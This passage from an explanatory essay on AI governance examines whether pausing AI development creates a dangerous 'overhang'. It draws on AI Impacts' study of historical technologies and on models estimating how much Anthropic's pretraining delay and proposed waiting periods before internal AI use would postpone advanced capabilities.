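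ChatGPT partly fits Christiano's description. Language models had improved for more than two years while most people paid no attention, and companies reacted suddenly when they noticed. But ChatGPT was only a little more capable than the models already on OpenAI's API. The gap that had built up was mostly between what the models could do and what people believed they could do.

The more common argument is that chip makers would carry on as before while AI progress was paused. If governments banned all progress in AI for five years, then when the ban ended, companies could immediately train models with far more computing power than anyone had used, and AI might jump to where it would have been without the ban. Society would have less time to adapt to each new level than if progress had been steady.

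For *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, examined several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 of its own case studies. It found no good example of a technology that progressed steadily, paused because of an outside cause, and then grew rapidly back to its old trend because some important input had improved in the meantime.

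The land speed record came closest to returning to its earlier trend after a pause, but did not quite reach it. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War took over industry, and engineers developed the jet engine for aircraft during the pause. Apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963, when a jet car broke the record and others soon went much faster. Progress stalled again two years later. Few people had put much money into the record, and someone might have built a jet car sooner if more had been at stake.

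Progress in optical cables fits the expected graph better, since it paused and then quickly returned to the trend. But it paused because engineers needed three improvements to work together before they could go further, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when someone halts a technology from outside.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled workers leave a banned field, and the workers are especially slow to return. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs. AI companies are among the main buyers of GPUs, so chip makers would probably improve them more slowly if training stopped.

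AI Impacts' search for overhangs is useful evidence, but few of the technologies it covered had ever been halted by outside constraints that were later fully lifted, so there were few chances to find one. AI Impacts concludes only that we should not expect a sudden jump by default after a pause in AI.

Its reasons also apply much less to a delay at one company. While Google held LaMDA back, other companies kept buying chips, investors stayed interested and researchers could move to a competitor. Google could therefore catch up quickly later, but mostly to a level its rivals had already reached, so the field as a whole would not jump ahead.

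There was something like an overhang in computing power from 2017 to 2020. GPT-3 used thousands of times as much compute as the transformer paper's experiments, and chips had improved by only a small fraction of that. Most of the difference came from OpenAI's willingness to use far more chips for far longer. AI Impacts would not count this as an overhang, because no ban had kept anyone from doing it earlier. It still suggests that a large stock of unused computing power can build up simply because nobody is convinced it is worth using.

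### Six weeks at one company

In November 2026, Anthropic decided to delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, modeled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6 percent of the six weeks (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

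The effect is so small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods and improving existing models, and the January run can use whatever they learn. It may therefore produce a better model than a November run would have.

Other companies also keep working when one is delayed, and the world reaches a dangerous capability when the first company does. Suppose three companies would reach it in 12, 13 and 15 months. If the leader loses six weeks, it arrives after about 13.4 months, but the second company still arrives after 13, so the world gains one month. If only the second company had paused, the world would have gained no time.

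Anthropic itself has argued in a statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is", according to press coverage quoted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that less careful competitors would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, because a slowdown would help them win and recruit. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described intense pressure not to slow down alone and asked the US government to support international tools for pacing the whole field.

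The three-company example assumes that no company's speed affects the others'. If a leader stops releasing models, its followers have less to copy and less reason to hurry, so the field could slow by more than the example suggests. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 illustrates how much a follower can gain from a competitor's release. The followers might instead see a chance to catch up and speed up their work.

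Delaying internal use has a larger effect in the model because companies now use AI to develop better AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it historically did, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI. A company that must wait to use each new model loses some of this help every time.

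| Wait before using each new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposes as law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the medians Lifland reports. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delay is longer than the wait because slower research on one AI model also postpones the next. It is still only a few months because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

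The two analyses share a model, so they are not independent, and nobody can yet check the model's predictions against what happens. Lifland says the results for the longer wait are highly uncertain. The results also depend on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. The forecasters expect AI to take over AI research very soon, most likely in 2027. If AI turns out to help less with research than they think, waiting to use it would lose less time.

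The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, so a finding that Anthropic's measures achieve little supports its case. The finding is still plausible, because it follows mostly from Anthropic having paused one training run and not its research. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before the most critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time.
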